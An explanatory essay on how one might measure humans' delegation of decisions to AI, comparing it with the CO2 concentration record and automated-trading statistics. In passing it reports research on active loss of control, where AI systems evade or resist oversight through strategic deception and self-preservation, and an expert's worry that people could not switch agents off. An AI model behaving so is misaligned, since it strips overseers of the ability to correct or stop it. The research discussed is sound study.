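# Measuring How Much Control Humans Have Delegated to AI Systems

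## What delegating control to AI means, and what a total would count

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system, or other software, make or carry out a choice that a person otherwise would. A bank delegates when it lets software approve a loan, an employer when it lets software schedule shifts, and a traveller when they let an AI agent (an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by sending messages or making payments) book a flight. Some researchers worry that enough of these ordinary cases together could leave people with little say in how economies and states run.

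Governments negotiating over a shared problem usually want a number. Climate negotiators can cite the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. A negotiator who thought the world was handing too much control to AI might cite the share of trades that algorithms place, the number of firms whose software directs their staff, or the payments AI agents made last month. There is no accepted way to add these up, and it isn't obvious that they are amounts of the same thing.

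### Why small delegations might add up

The comparison with emissions rests on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which considers which technologies could devastate civilisation unless the world became much better at governing itself. In some cases a few destructive people would be enough, as with a bomb that anyone could build at home. Bostrom calls a different case a Type-2b vulnerability, in which a great many actors each have reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. The example is a world in which greenhouse gases heat the planet far more than they really do. Drivers there need not be malicious. Each gets the whole benefit of a trip and bears a tiny share of the warming, so catching bad actors does little good. People would have to agree on limits and check that others kept to them.

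Delegation has at least the incentives of a Type-2b case. A bank that lets software decide small loans saves money and answers customers faster, and a rival that keeps a loan officer on every file looks slow and expensive. The possible harm, a society that depends less and less on human judgement, falls on everyone. It is much harder to tell whether that harm could reach the scale Bostrom had in mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail, in six steps, that it could.

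1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing built into them guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them on course. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to run, so they cannot neglect people for long.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their work.
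4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies can turn economic power into favourable policy, and favourable policy into more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

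In this scenario, humans lose control mainly through competition, and no AI system has to rebel. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that give it up. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement harder to avoid.

The argument depends most on step two, which is also the hardest step to test. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy still consists largely of people producing things for people. But they concede that the importance of this dependence on people is hard to see because it has never been absent. For the same reason, nobody can check the claim against a past case. Someone could grant that states need workers today and still expect courts, constitutions and habit to protect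 people long after states stopped needing them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* separates absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot afford basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay well off while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Bostrom's threshold for devastation was an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Relative disempowerment could become severe without causing deaths or reducing GDP, which might even boom throughout, so these measures could miss it. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore lists estimating the degree of disempowerment among the work needed to address the risk.

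The International AI Safety Report distinguishes active from passive loss of control, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Most research on losing control of AI looks for the active kind, in which an AI system evades or resists human oversight. Delegation belongs to the passive kind, in which people hand over important decisions because their competitors do, or because they trust the results, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. Gradual disempowerment is passive loss of control across a whole society.

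Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that would matter for active loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. They did not cover passive loss of control, which laboratory tests of a model could not settle because that would take records of who decides what inside banks, offices and ministries.

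### How experts rank the risk

Without such records, expert opinion is the nearest thing to a general assessment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for two scenarios, business as usual and a world that takes pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

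One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which the study defines partly as people delegating key decisions to AI systems. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed knowledge of it. It was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. It also fell outside the top five when all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that worried them most. With precautions in place, the panel's average estimate of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%.

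That is still a large number for a catastrophe within five years, though it may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a forecasting record do, and that worried experts may be more likely to answer such surveys.

The ranking may instead understate the risk. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to privacy and democratic norms, but it did not count people's loss of influence over decisions as a harm in itself. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Five years is also a short window for a slow process. One panellist named the risk as a top concern because the chance to avoid the worst cases might fall within those years, even if those cases came later. The same panellist feared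 that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not switch them off.

The risk also spans more than one category. Overreliance on AI was a separate entry, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity, and Saeri and colleagues bring in the gradual disempowerment argument when they discuss why risks such as power centralization persist. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warned against combining the entries' probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. In any case, the panel judged how bad the harm might be and did not estimate how much control people had delegated.

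### Delegation, control and authority

Control here means the ability to set goals, see whether events are meeting them, and change or stop what is happening, so people can delegate a decision without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and parts whose goals fit together.

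Suppose a bank wants to keep its losses on small loans below 2%, and software does this better than its loan officers did. The bank has delegated thousands of decisions and gained control over its losses. The officers have lost some control, and an applicant who cannot find out why the bank refused a loan may have lost some too. Chin and colleagues say that control comes in degrees and depends on whose control is in question and at what level, and that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. So a count of delegated decisions is at best a proxy for lost control, and it will sometimes rise when control has increased.

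A second complication is that the person who officially decides may not be the one whose judgement counts. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this for human organisations in "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which is effective influence over the decision. In their model, a boss has formal authority and a subordinate proposes projects. The boss has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the options, and the subordinate has probability *e*. The boss picks her own favourite if she has learned enough, and otherwise will normally accept an informed subordinate's proposal, since choosing without that knowledge could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

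The boss could be a loan officer and the subordinate a piece of software. If the officer studies one file in ten closely enough to form a view, and the software always has a recommendation, then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 1, and the software has real authority over 90% of the loans. If the bank doubles the officer's caseload and *E* falls to 0.05, the figure rises to 95%, even though no rule has changed and the officer still signs everything.

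Engineers have a finer scale for the official arrangement. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels of automation in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Applied to a loan, the levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | What happens to the loan application |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer decides; the computer only carries out the decision |
| 2 | Software sets out the possible offers; the officer chooses |
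| 3 | Software also suggests one offer, which the officer may ignore |
| 4 | Software selects an offer; the officer decides whether to make it |
| 5 | Software selects an offer and sends it if the officer approves |
| 6 | Software selects an offer and sends it unless the officer stops it in time |
| 7 | Software decides and sends the answer, then always informs the officer |
| 8 | As level 7, but the officer hears of it only on asking |
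| 9 | As level 7, but the software determines whether the officer hears of it |
| 10 | Software also determines whether to act on the application at all |

The big step for the officer is from level 5 to level 6, where silence starts to count as approval instead of refusal. But the levels only give an order. The step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, so an "average level of automation" for a bank, let alone a country, would have no clear meaning. The official level can also mislead. An officer at level 5 who approves three hundred offers a day without reading them is working at something close to level 7. The override rate, meaning how often people change or reject what a system proposes, can hint at this, but a low rate is ambiguous because the software may be good or the officers may have stopped checking it.

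### Five choices behind any total

RAND, a US research organisation, has proposed formal metrics of who can decide. Counting delegated decisions instead requires making five choices first. A hypothetical month at the bank shows how much the total depends on them. The bank receives 1,000 loan applications. Software refuses 500 outright and grants 300 loans of $5,000 each. It sends the other 200 applications, each for $100,000, to an officer, with a recommendation on each. The officer follows the recommendation in 190 cases and grants 100 of the 200 loans.

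A total depends on its unit, which is what counts as one delegated decision. Software made 800 decisions if only cases without an officer count, and 990 if cases where the officer followed the recommendation count too. The officer may have agreed with many of those 190 recommendations after reading the file.

The delegated share depends on which total it is measured against. Software working without an officer handled 80% of applications and 75% of the loans granted, but only 13% of the money lent ($1.5 million out of $11.5 million). All three figures are correct, and a bank could choose whichever suited it.

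Calculating a total also requires deciding how much each decision counts. Weighting by money makes a $5,000 loan count one-twentieth as much as a $100,000 loan, even if the smaller loan keeps a family housed and the larger one buys a boat. Money at least provides a common scale for loans, but no one has a common scale for comparing a loan with a prison sentence.

A total could count delegated control as a stock, which is an amount that exists at a moment, or as a flow, which is what happens over a period. The 800 decisions are a flow, while the software's standing permission to decide small loans is closer to a stock. If applications halve next month, the number of decisions will probably fall too, even though the bank hasn't reduced the software's permission.

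**Reversibility.** Two banks can report the same 80% but differ in how easily they could return the decisions to people. One still employs officers who could take over the small loans immediately. The other let its officers go years ago, and applications would pile up while it hired and trained new ones.

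## Carbon dioxide in parts per million: why one number works

Most of the choices needed to count the bank's decisions are easy to make for carbon dioxide in the air. The unit is a molecule. The denominator is all the molecules in dry air, so 427 parts per million (ppm) means that 427 of every million molecules are carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide molecules are all alike, so they need no weighting, and the figure is a stock. Still, someone had to work out how to measure it well, and governments have never agreed to base their goals on it.

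### The record since 1958

Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, proposed in 1956 to measure carbon dioxide at remote places, including the South Pole and Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Remoteness mattered because the concentration near cities and forests can vary widely within a day. According to the Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve*, Keeling bought four infrared gas analysers with money from the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. One went to Mauna Loa in March 1958, and the reading on the first day was 313 ppm.

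Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light of certain wavelengths, while nitrogen and oxygen, which make up about 99% of dry air, let that light through. An infrared analyser shines the light through a tube of dried air and measures how much reaches a detector. The more carbon dioxide in the tube, the less light gets through. The detector produces an electrical signal rather than a concentration, so the operators calibrate the instrument with gases whose concentration they know. NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, checks the Mauna Loa air against two such reference gases every hour. If one held 420 ppm and the other 440, a signal halfway between theirs would mean roughly 430.

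The published figure also leaves out some readings. The volcano gives off carbon dioxide, and plants lower down take it up. According to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026), the agency therefore uses only the hours with "background" conditions, when neither distorts the reading much. It averages those hours into days and the days into months.

Keeling found that the concentration peaks every May, falls while northern plants grow and climbs again from autumn, and that it also rises from one year to the next. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Scripps measured 432.00 ppm and NOAA, which has kept a separate record on Mauna Loa since 1974, measured 432.3 ppm. The two measurements differ by less than 0.1%. By October NOAA's monthly average had fallen to 426.69 ppm, according to EcoPortal's *La NOAA registra un récord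 en el ritmo de crecimiento del CO₂* (2026). That fall was seasonal, and the October average was still 1.82 ppm higher than a year earlier. Before industrialisation the level was about 280 ppm.

Growth in the worldwide average has also sped up, from about 1.6 ppm a year in the 1980s to 2.5 ppm a year from 2016 to 2025, according to NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026).

Maintaining such a record takes effort. In November 2022, lava from Mauna Loa buried more than a mile of the observatory's access road. Scripps and NOAA took measurements from neighbouring Maunakea until staff could reach the old site by helicopter and restart it the following July. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* that the observatory faced funding cuts in May 2026.

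### One mountain, one atmosphere

Measurements from a single mountain can approximate the global level of carbon dioxide because winds spread the gas around each hemisphere within months and between the hemispheres in about a year. In *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, Betts, Jones and colleagues forecast an annual average of 429.4 ppm at Mauna Loa, 2.37 ppm more than in 2025, which puts the 2025 average at about 427.0 ppm. That is within about a third of one per cent of NOAA's global average for 2025, 425.62 ppm, which is based on air that its staff and partners collect at remote sites around the world.

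The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, reported a different worldwide average for the same year, 426.8 ppm, in *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). The average depends a little on which stations are included, but a difference of 1.2 ppm is too small to change any negotiator's position.

Because carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it came from. A tonne from a Polish power station warms Brazil as much as a tonne from a Brazilian forest fire does.

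Carbon dioxide also builds up in the air. Oceans and land absorb about half of what people emit in a year and the rest stays in the air, where WMO says it affects the climate for decades and even centuries. The concentration therefore still reflects emissions from the 1960s, and it can rise even when annual emissions fall. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projected a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions for the year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but the concentration went on rising.

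A short calculation links the tonnes that people emit to the parts per million in the air. The atmosphere holds about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of dry air, a mole being a fixed number of molecules. One millionth of that is 1.77 × 10¹⁴ moles, and a mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams. Multiplying the two gives 7.8 × 10¹⁵ grams, so

1 ppm ≈ 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

People emitted 42.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, an annual account of the world's carbon. If all of it had stayed in the air, the concentration would have risen by 5.4 ppm. It rose by 3.73 ppm, which means an unusually large share stayed in the air.

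Researchers cannot tell from the air samples who emitted what, so governments compile inventories. For fossil fuels, this mostly means multiplying the amount of coal, oil and gas a country burns by the carbon content of each. Every 12 tonnes of carbon make 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Since inventories and air samples can be converted to the same unit, researchers can compare them and would notice a large enough mistake in the world total.

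An error in reported emissions would have to be large to show up in atmospheric measurements. The 2024 accounts put emissions at 11.6 billion tonnes of carbon. They also estimate that 7.9 billion tonnes stayed in the air, oceans took up 3.4 billion, and plants and soils took up 1.9 billion. These three amounts add up to 13.2 billion tonnes, 1.6 billion more than estimated emissions. The most likely source of the gap is the figure for plants and soils, which has an uncertainty of 1.1 billion tonnes either way. The gap is 14% of emissions, or nearly 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is more than the United States emits from fossil fuels in a year. Atmospheric measurements limit how wrong all the inventories together can be over the long run, but they would not reveal that a single country had understated its emissions.

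### From parts per million to heat

Carbon dioxide warms the planet through the same property that makes Keeling's analyser work. The Earth's surface gives off infrared light, and the gas absorbs some of it on the way out. Climate scientists express the effect as radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth takes in and the energy it gives off, in watts per square metre. In 1998 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues fitted a simple formula to detailed models of how light passes through the air:

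ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

*C* is the current concentration, *C₀* is the starting concentration, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a rise from 280 to 430 ppm, the ratio is 1.536, its logarithm is 0.429, and the forcing is 2.30 watts per square metre. The October 2026 concentration of 426.69 ppm gives a forcing of 2.25, and NOAA's figure for the May peak gives 2.32.

Since the seasons move the result by that much, a yearly average is the better input. NOAA's global average for 2025 and its starting point of 278.3 ppm give 2.27 watts per square metre. NOAA gets 2.37 because it uses a newer, longer formula and includes quick responses in clouds, water vapour and air temperature, which raise carbon dioxide's effect by about 5%. Either value is roughly 1% of the 240 watts per square metre that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. NOAA puts the general uncertainty of such formulas at about 10%.

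Because of the logarithm, each extra ppm adds less than the one before. Going from 280 to 281 ppm adds 0.019 watts per square metre, and going from 427 to 428 adds 0.0125. At any given moment, another tonne still has the same effect whoever emits it.

The concentration of carbon dioxide is firmly connected to how much heat is trapped, but how much warming that heat causes is less certain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, judged in 2021 that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by between 2.5 and 4 °C in the long run. The effects on floods, harvests and deaths are even more uncertain, and depend heavily on how people adapt.

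### Weights for the other gases

Carbon dioxide accounts for 66% of the forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases. A single total also has to include methane, nitrous oxide and a couple of dozen industrial gases, which can't be combined just by counting molecules.

The usual method is the global warming potential, which is the total forcing a kilogram of a gas causes over a set number of years, divided by the total for a kilogram of carbon dioxide. For methane, the result depends heavily on the number of years, because methane is powerful but lasts only about 12 years on average. In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, a tonne of methane from fossil fuels counts as 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but only 29.8 over 100.

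Suppose a coal plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a gas plant with the same output would emit 500 tonnes and leak 10 tonnes of methane. Over 100 years, the methane counts as 298 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gas plant's total is 798 tonnes and switching from coal helps. Over 20 years, the same 10 tonnes of methane count as 825 tonnes, so the total is 1,325 tonnes and switching hurts.

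Physics determines the weight for any given period, but not which period to use. Someone who fears crossing a tipping point in the 2040s has reason to choose 20 years, while someone concerned with the climate of the next century has reason to choose 100. Countries use 100-year weights when they report under the Paris Agreement. New York State's 2019 climate law uses 20-year weights, which make leaks from gas pipes count for far more.

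NOAA's index doesn't require choosing a period because it adds up only the forcing from gases in the air now, whatever happens to them later. For 2025 the total was 3.59 watts per square metre. Putting that into Myhre's formula and solving for *C* gives about 544 ppm, the concentration at which carbon dioxide alone would trap as much heat. NOAA also divides the total by its 1990 value, which gives 1.56, a rise of 56%.

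This is a composite index, which weights and combines several measures into one number, and it is about as well-founded as such indexes get. NOAA still changed its weights in 2023, when it began to include the quick responses in clouds and temperature. The change lowered methane's forcing by 14% and raised carbon dioxide's by 5% for every year back to 1979. These revisions partly cancelled out, so the overall index for 2025 moved by only 0.012. An index weighted by a committee's judgement would have no such protection against large shifts when its weights were revised.

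### Which number should governments aim at?

No treaty has set a limit in parts per million. The UN climate convention of 1992 aimed to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a safe level but did not specify that level. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of richer countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Each country writes its own pledge under the agreement, usually in terms of emissions.

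Countries have good reasons to write their pledges in emissions. No country controls the concentration, and one year's cuts would be too small to detect in it. For example, the fall in fossil emissions projected for 2026 is about 0.15 billion tonnes, or 0.02 ppm even if oceans and land absorbed none of it. NOAA's uncertainty for a single year's worldwide rise is about 0.08 ppm.

Natural swings are larger still. In 2024 fossil emissions grew by 1.1%, but the air gained nearly 40% more carbon than in 2023. Betts and colleagues expected La Niña, a cool phase of the Pacific, to slow the rise slightly in 2026 by helping plants and soils absorb more carbon. El Niño, the warm phase, does the opposite, and the Met Office's *Climate News* (2026) predicted a particularly large rise for 2027. A government therefore could not reasonably take credit for a single slow year.

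The yearly average at Mauna Loa rose from about 356 ppm when governments adopted the 1992 convention to 364 in the year of the Kyoto Protocol, 401 in the year of the Paris Agreement and 427 in 2025. This rise does not prove that the agreements achieved nothing. The stock of carbon dioxide grows for as long as emissions exceed what oceans and land absorb, so even large cuts would at first only slow its growth, and nobody can observe the same decades without the treaties. Negotiators had an excellent measure throughout, but it was not enough to make them stop the rise. By contrast, concentrations of the main chlorofluorocarbons, which the treaty on the ozone layer restricts, have been falling since the mid-2000s.

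David Victor, a political scientist, and Charles Kennel, a physicist and former director of Scripps, argued in "Ditch the 2 °C warming goal", a commentary in *Nature* in October 2014, that the target was effectively out of reach and let governments claim to be acting while they did little. They also thought temperature was a poor gauge. Average surface temperature had barely risen since 1998, although greenhouse gases were trapping more heat every year, because most of that heat was going into the oceans.

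Victor and Kennel wanted governments to follow several "vital signs" instead, including the heat in the oceans and temperatures in the far north. They preferred concentrations of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases as a goal that governments could act on. Governments could agree on a level for 2030 or 2050 and work back from it to their own emissions.

Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in Potsdam, replied on the blog *RealClimate* that a few years of slow warming, which natural variation explains, have no bearing on a long-term limit. He also defended surface temperature as the measure closest to what people and ecosystems experience. The deep ocean responds so slowly that its heat would keep rising for centuries after the surface stopped warming, which makes it an awkward target. On feasibility, the IPCC's 2014 assessment included scenarios that stayed below 2 °C at a cost of about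 0.06 percentage points of consumption growth a year. Those scenarios assumed that every country started cutting emissions at once and that all the necessary technologies were available, and Victor and Kennel did not trust such assumptions.

The 11 years to 2025 were the warmest on record, according to WMO, so Rahmstorf was right about the slow years. Victor and Kennel's argument about feasibility also looks stronger than it did. Long-term warming is now about 1.4 °C and growing by roughly a quarter of a degree a decade, which would take it to 2 °C around 2050. The world spent its first full week above 2 °C in November 2026, according to *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (Baddour, 2026). That week did not breach the Paris limit, which concerns averages over decades, but it is easy to mistake for a breach. A slow rise in parts per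 million seldom causes that confusion.

A concentration goal would not have ended the argument, because governments must decide how much warming they will tolerate before they can choose between 430 and 450 ppm. They would also still have to divide the emissions cuts among themselves, and most of the negotiations have stalled on that question.

A measure of delegation to AI need not match carbon dioxide in every respect to be useful. These are the properties to check it for:

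1. Each unit counts the same as every other, whoever adds it.
2. The quantity mixes, so that a reading in one place can stand for the whole.
3. It persists as a stock, and what people did years ago still shows in today's figure.
4. Outsiders can measure it directly, without relying on reports from the firms and governments concerned.
5. A tested relationship connects the total to the harm that people want to avoid.
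6. The contributions of separate firms and states add up to the total, at least roughly, so that each can see its own part.

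## Automated trading: the share of orders and decisions made by algorithms

People have measured delegation in trading for longer than in any other field. Exchanges record every order electronically, regulators can require firms to identify who placed it, and consultants have published estimates of the share placed by algorithms since the mid-2000s. If the share of decisions delegated to algorithms is a good measure of control in any field, it should be one in trading.

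A trading algorithm is code that determines something about an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or for how many shares. Many published figures cover only high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast connections to place and cancel orders within fractions of a second.

### Two fields in a European trade report

When an investment firm in the EU buys or sells a share, bond or derivative that trades on an exchange, it normally has to report the transaction to its national regulator. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, sets out 65 fields for the report. Field 57 holds a code for the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, meaning what to buy or sell. Field 59 holds a code for the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes choosing the exchange and the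 conditions of the order. The firm must give each algorithm its own code and may not reuse that code for another.

Suppose a firm buys 10,000 shares in a carmaker with its own money. It could fill in the two fields in four ways.

| Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution | How the firm bought the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A trader chose the carmaker and placed the orders by hand |
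| Person | Algorithm | A trader chose the carmaker; software split the purchase into small orders over the afternoon |
| Algorithm | Person | Software chose the carmaker; a trader decided where and how to buy |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | Software chose the carmaker and placed the orders |

If the firm made one trade of each kind, algorithms would be responsible for half of its investment decisions and half of its executions. They would be responsible for at least one of these steps in three of the four trades, and for both steps in only one. The delegated share is therefore 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on what is counted.

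In practice, a person and an algorithm often work on an execution together, but the firm can enter only one of them in the field. It enters whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance, so two firms that work the same way could report differently. Field 57 applies only when the firm made the investment decision, either for itself or for a client who had given it discretion. If a client's own software chose the shares and the firm only carried out the order, the firm doesn't report that software there.

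One purchase can also produce several reports. According to ESMA (2020), the EU's financial markets regulator, when firm A buys shares through firm B's execution algorithm, firm B enters that algorithm in field 59. Firm A enters the person or algorithm on its own side that was responsible for using B's. The same purchase can therefore appear as human in one report and algorithmic in the other, and adding up the reports would count it twice.

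The Commission wanted the codes so that regulators could trace market abuse to a particular trader or program. National regulators could also use them to calculate how often firms name an algorithm, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish these figures. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. Both have been reviewing the reports to reduce the burden on firms, so a data series based on the two fields might not last.

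### Where "60 to 73%" comes from

There are no official totals, so writers often repeat the same estimates. Algorithms supposedly handle 60 to 73% of trading in US shares, 40 to 50% in European shares and more than 70% in futures (contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now). Cocksedge (2026), in *Beyond the Data*, gave all three figures and credited a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, along with JP Morgan and Bloomberg. The survey covers currencies and interest-rate derivatives, so it is an unlikely source for figures about shares.

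The two ends of the US range match estimates from 2009. In February, Aite Group's *New World Order* (2009) put high-frequency firms at more than 60% of average daily volume. In July, *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, 2009) reported an estimate of "as much as 73 per cent", up from 30% in 2005, by another consultancy, TABB Group. TABB soon lowered its estimate to 70%, according to the financial news service Mondo Visione, and by October TABB's research director was giving 61%. A third consultancy, Celent, estimated 42% for the last quarter of 2009, using assumptions about how widely hedge funds and other firms had adopted fast strategies.

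These estimates were all for high-frequency trading, but later writers applied them to algorithmic trading in general. Skinner (2010) complained about that confusion at the time and noted that Wikipedia had credited the 73% to Aite. The estimates for the two categories are also inconsistent. Euromoney's *Investment banking* put algorithmic trading at about 28% of US share trading in 2005, slightly less than TABB's 30% for high-frequency trading alone. High-frequency trading is a type of algorithmic trading, so the consultancies must have been counting different things.

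Better evidence exists for Europe, though the estimate also depends on how high-frequency trading is defined. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (ESMA, 2014) examined 100 shares from nine countries during May 2013. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded. The share was 43% when the study instead counted any firm that changed or cancelled its orders very quickly.

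The figure for futures is easier to defend because CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, requires traders to mark each order as manual or automated. Richard Haynes and John Roberts, economists at the US futures regulator, used those marks in a 2015 paper and found that automated trading was involved in well over half of the volume in currency futures and a much smaller share of the volume in livestock futures.

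The US range therefore comes from two rough estimates, now 17 years old, of high-frequency trading, which is only one part of algorithmic trading. The range could still be about right for high-frequency trading today, but a negotiator couldn't use it to tell whether delegation had risen or fallen since 2009.

Newer surveys often count firms instead of trades. Cocksedge reported that about 63% of the hedge funds in a 2025 survey used algorithms for more than half of the value they traded, up from 59% a year earlier. That percentage gives every fund equal weight, regardless of size.

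### What Japan's register shows

Japan counts high-speed trading directly. Reuters (2016) reported that high-frequency traders placed about 70% of orders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in 2016, amid concerns that they could destabilise the market and put small investors at a disadvantage. Since April 2018 such firms have had to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the country's financial regulator, and 55 were registered at the end of June 2025.

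The FSA combines the register with the exchanges' records. The approximate shares below come from the FSA's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), which covers January 2024 to June 2025.

| High-speed traders' share of | Tokyo: shares | Osaka: futures and options |
|---|---|---|
| New orders | 75% | 99% |
| Cancelled orders | 85% | 99% |
| Executed orders | 30–40% | 65% |
| Value traded | 32–37% | 35–50% |

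Most of the difference between the rows comes from cancelled orders. A firm that offers to buy and sell all day has to withdraw its offers whenever the market moves, so it may place hundreds of orders for each one that leads to a trade. In Osaka, about 85% of high-speed traders' orders were of a type that automatically cancels any part not filled immediately.

In June 2025, high-speed traders placed 78% of all orders in Tokyo, counting changes and cancellations, but accounted for 32% of the value traded. Dividing share of value by share of orders gives 0.41 (32/78) for high-speed traders and 3.09 (68/22) for everyone else, so an average high-speed order led to about 13% as much trading by value as an average order from another trader. In Osaka that month, high-speed traders accounted for 99% of orders and 33% of value, so someone could alarm or reassure people by choosing which figure to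 cite. Cryptocurrency payments made by AI agents can also be measured by either number or value.

Value is the better guide to how much money software moves. But orders may matter more for prices, because even an order that its owner soon cancels can affect what other traders are willing to pay.

The share of value in Osaka also drops every third month. It fell from 45% in May 2025 to 33% in June, with similar drops in March and the previous December. The main share-index futures expire in those months, and many investors move their positions into the next contract. The most likely explanation is that this extra trading increases the total value against which the share is measured. Someone who saw only the May and June figures might mistake the drop for a shift from algorithmic to human trading.

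The register also leaves out slower software. If a pension fund's broker uses a program to spread a purchase over a day, the FSA counts the trade with trades placed by hand.

### How much the algorithm decides

Many trading algorithms decide very little. Third Way's *The Need For Speed* gives the example of a program that sells Coca-Cola shares at 5% of the total volume traded each hour. If a million shares change hands in an hour, the program sells no more than 50,000. A person has already decided to sell, chosen the company and set the pace. The program follows a fixed rule.

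ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance for national regulators, interprets EU law's definition of algorithmic trading broadly. Trading is algorithmic if software determines any feature of an order other than where to send it, even if a trader has to approve every order. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. The definition covers everything from about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where software selects and a person decides, to level 10.

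ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms "an exception". By this definition, the delegated share must already be close to its maximum, so it could hardly rise even if firms let algorithms make far more of their decisions. The algorithmic share of investment decisions in field 57 could still rise, because that field records a person as the decision-maker when a trader chooses the shares and software places the orders.

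Some trading algorithms use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data, while others follow rules that a programmer wrote out. A code in field 57 doesn't distinguish the two. ESMA warned that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material, untested change in a machine-learning system's behaviour, and recommended that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Trading algorithms are not currently on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which the EU reviews every year.

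### Do people lose control when the share is high?

The best-known test of automated trading came on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. In a joint report that September, the two main US market regulators said an investment company had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 that afternoon. The company had set its algorithm to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

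High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and then quickly sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

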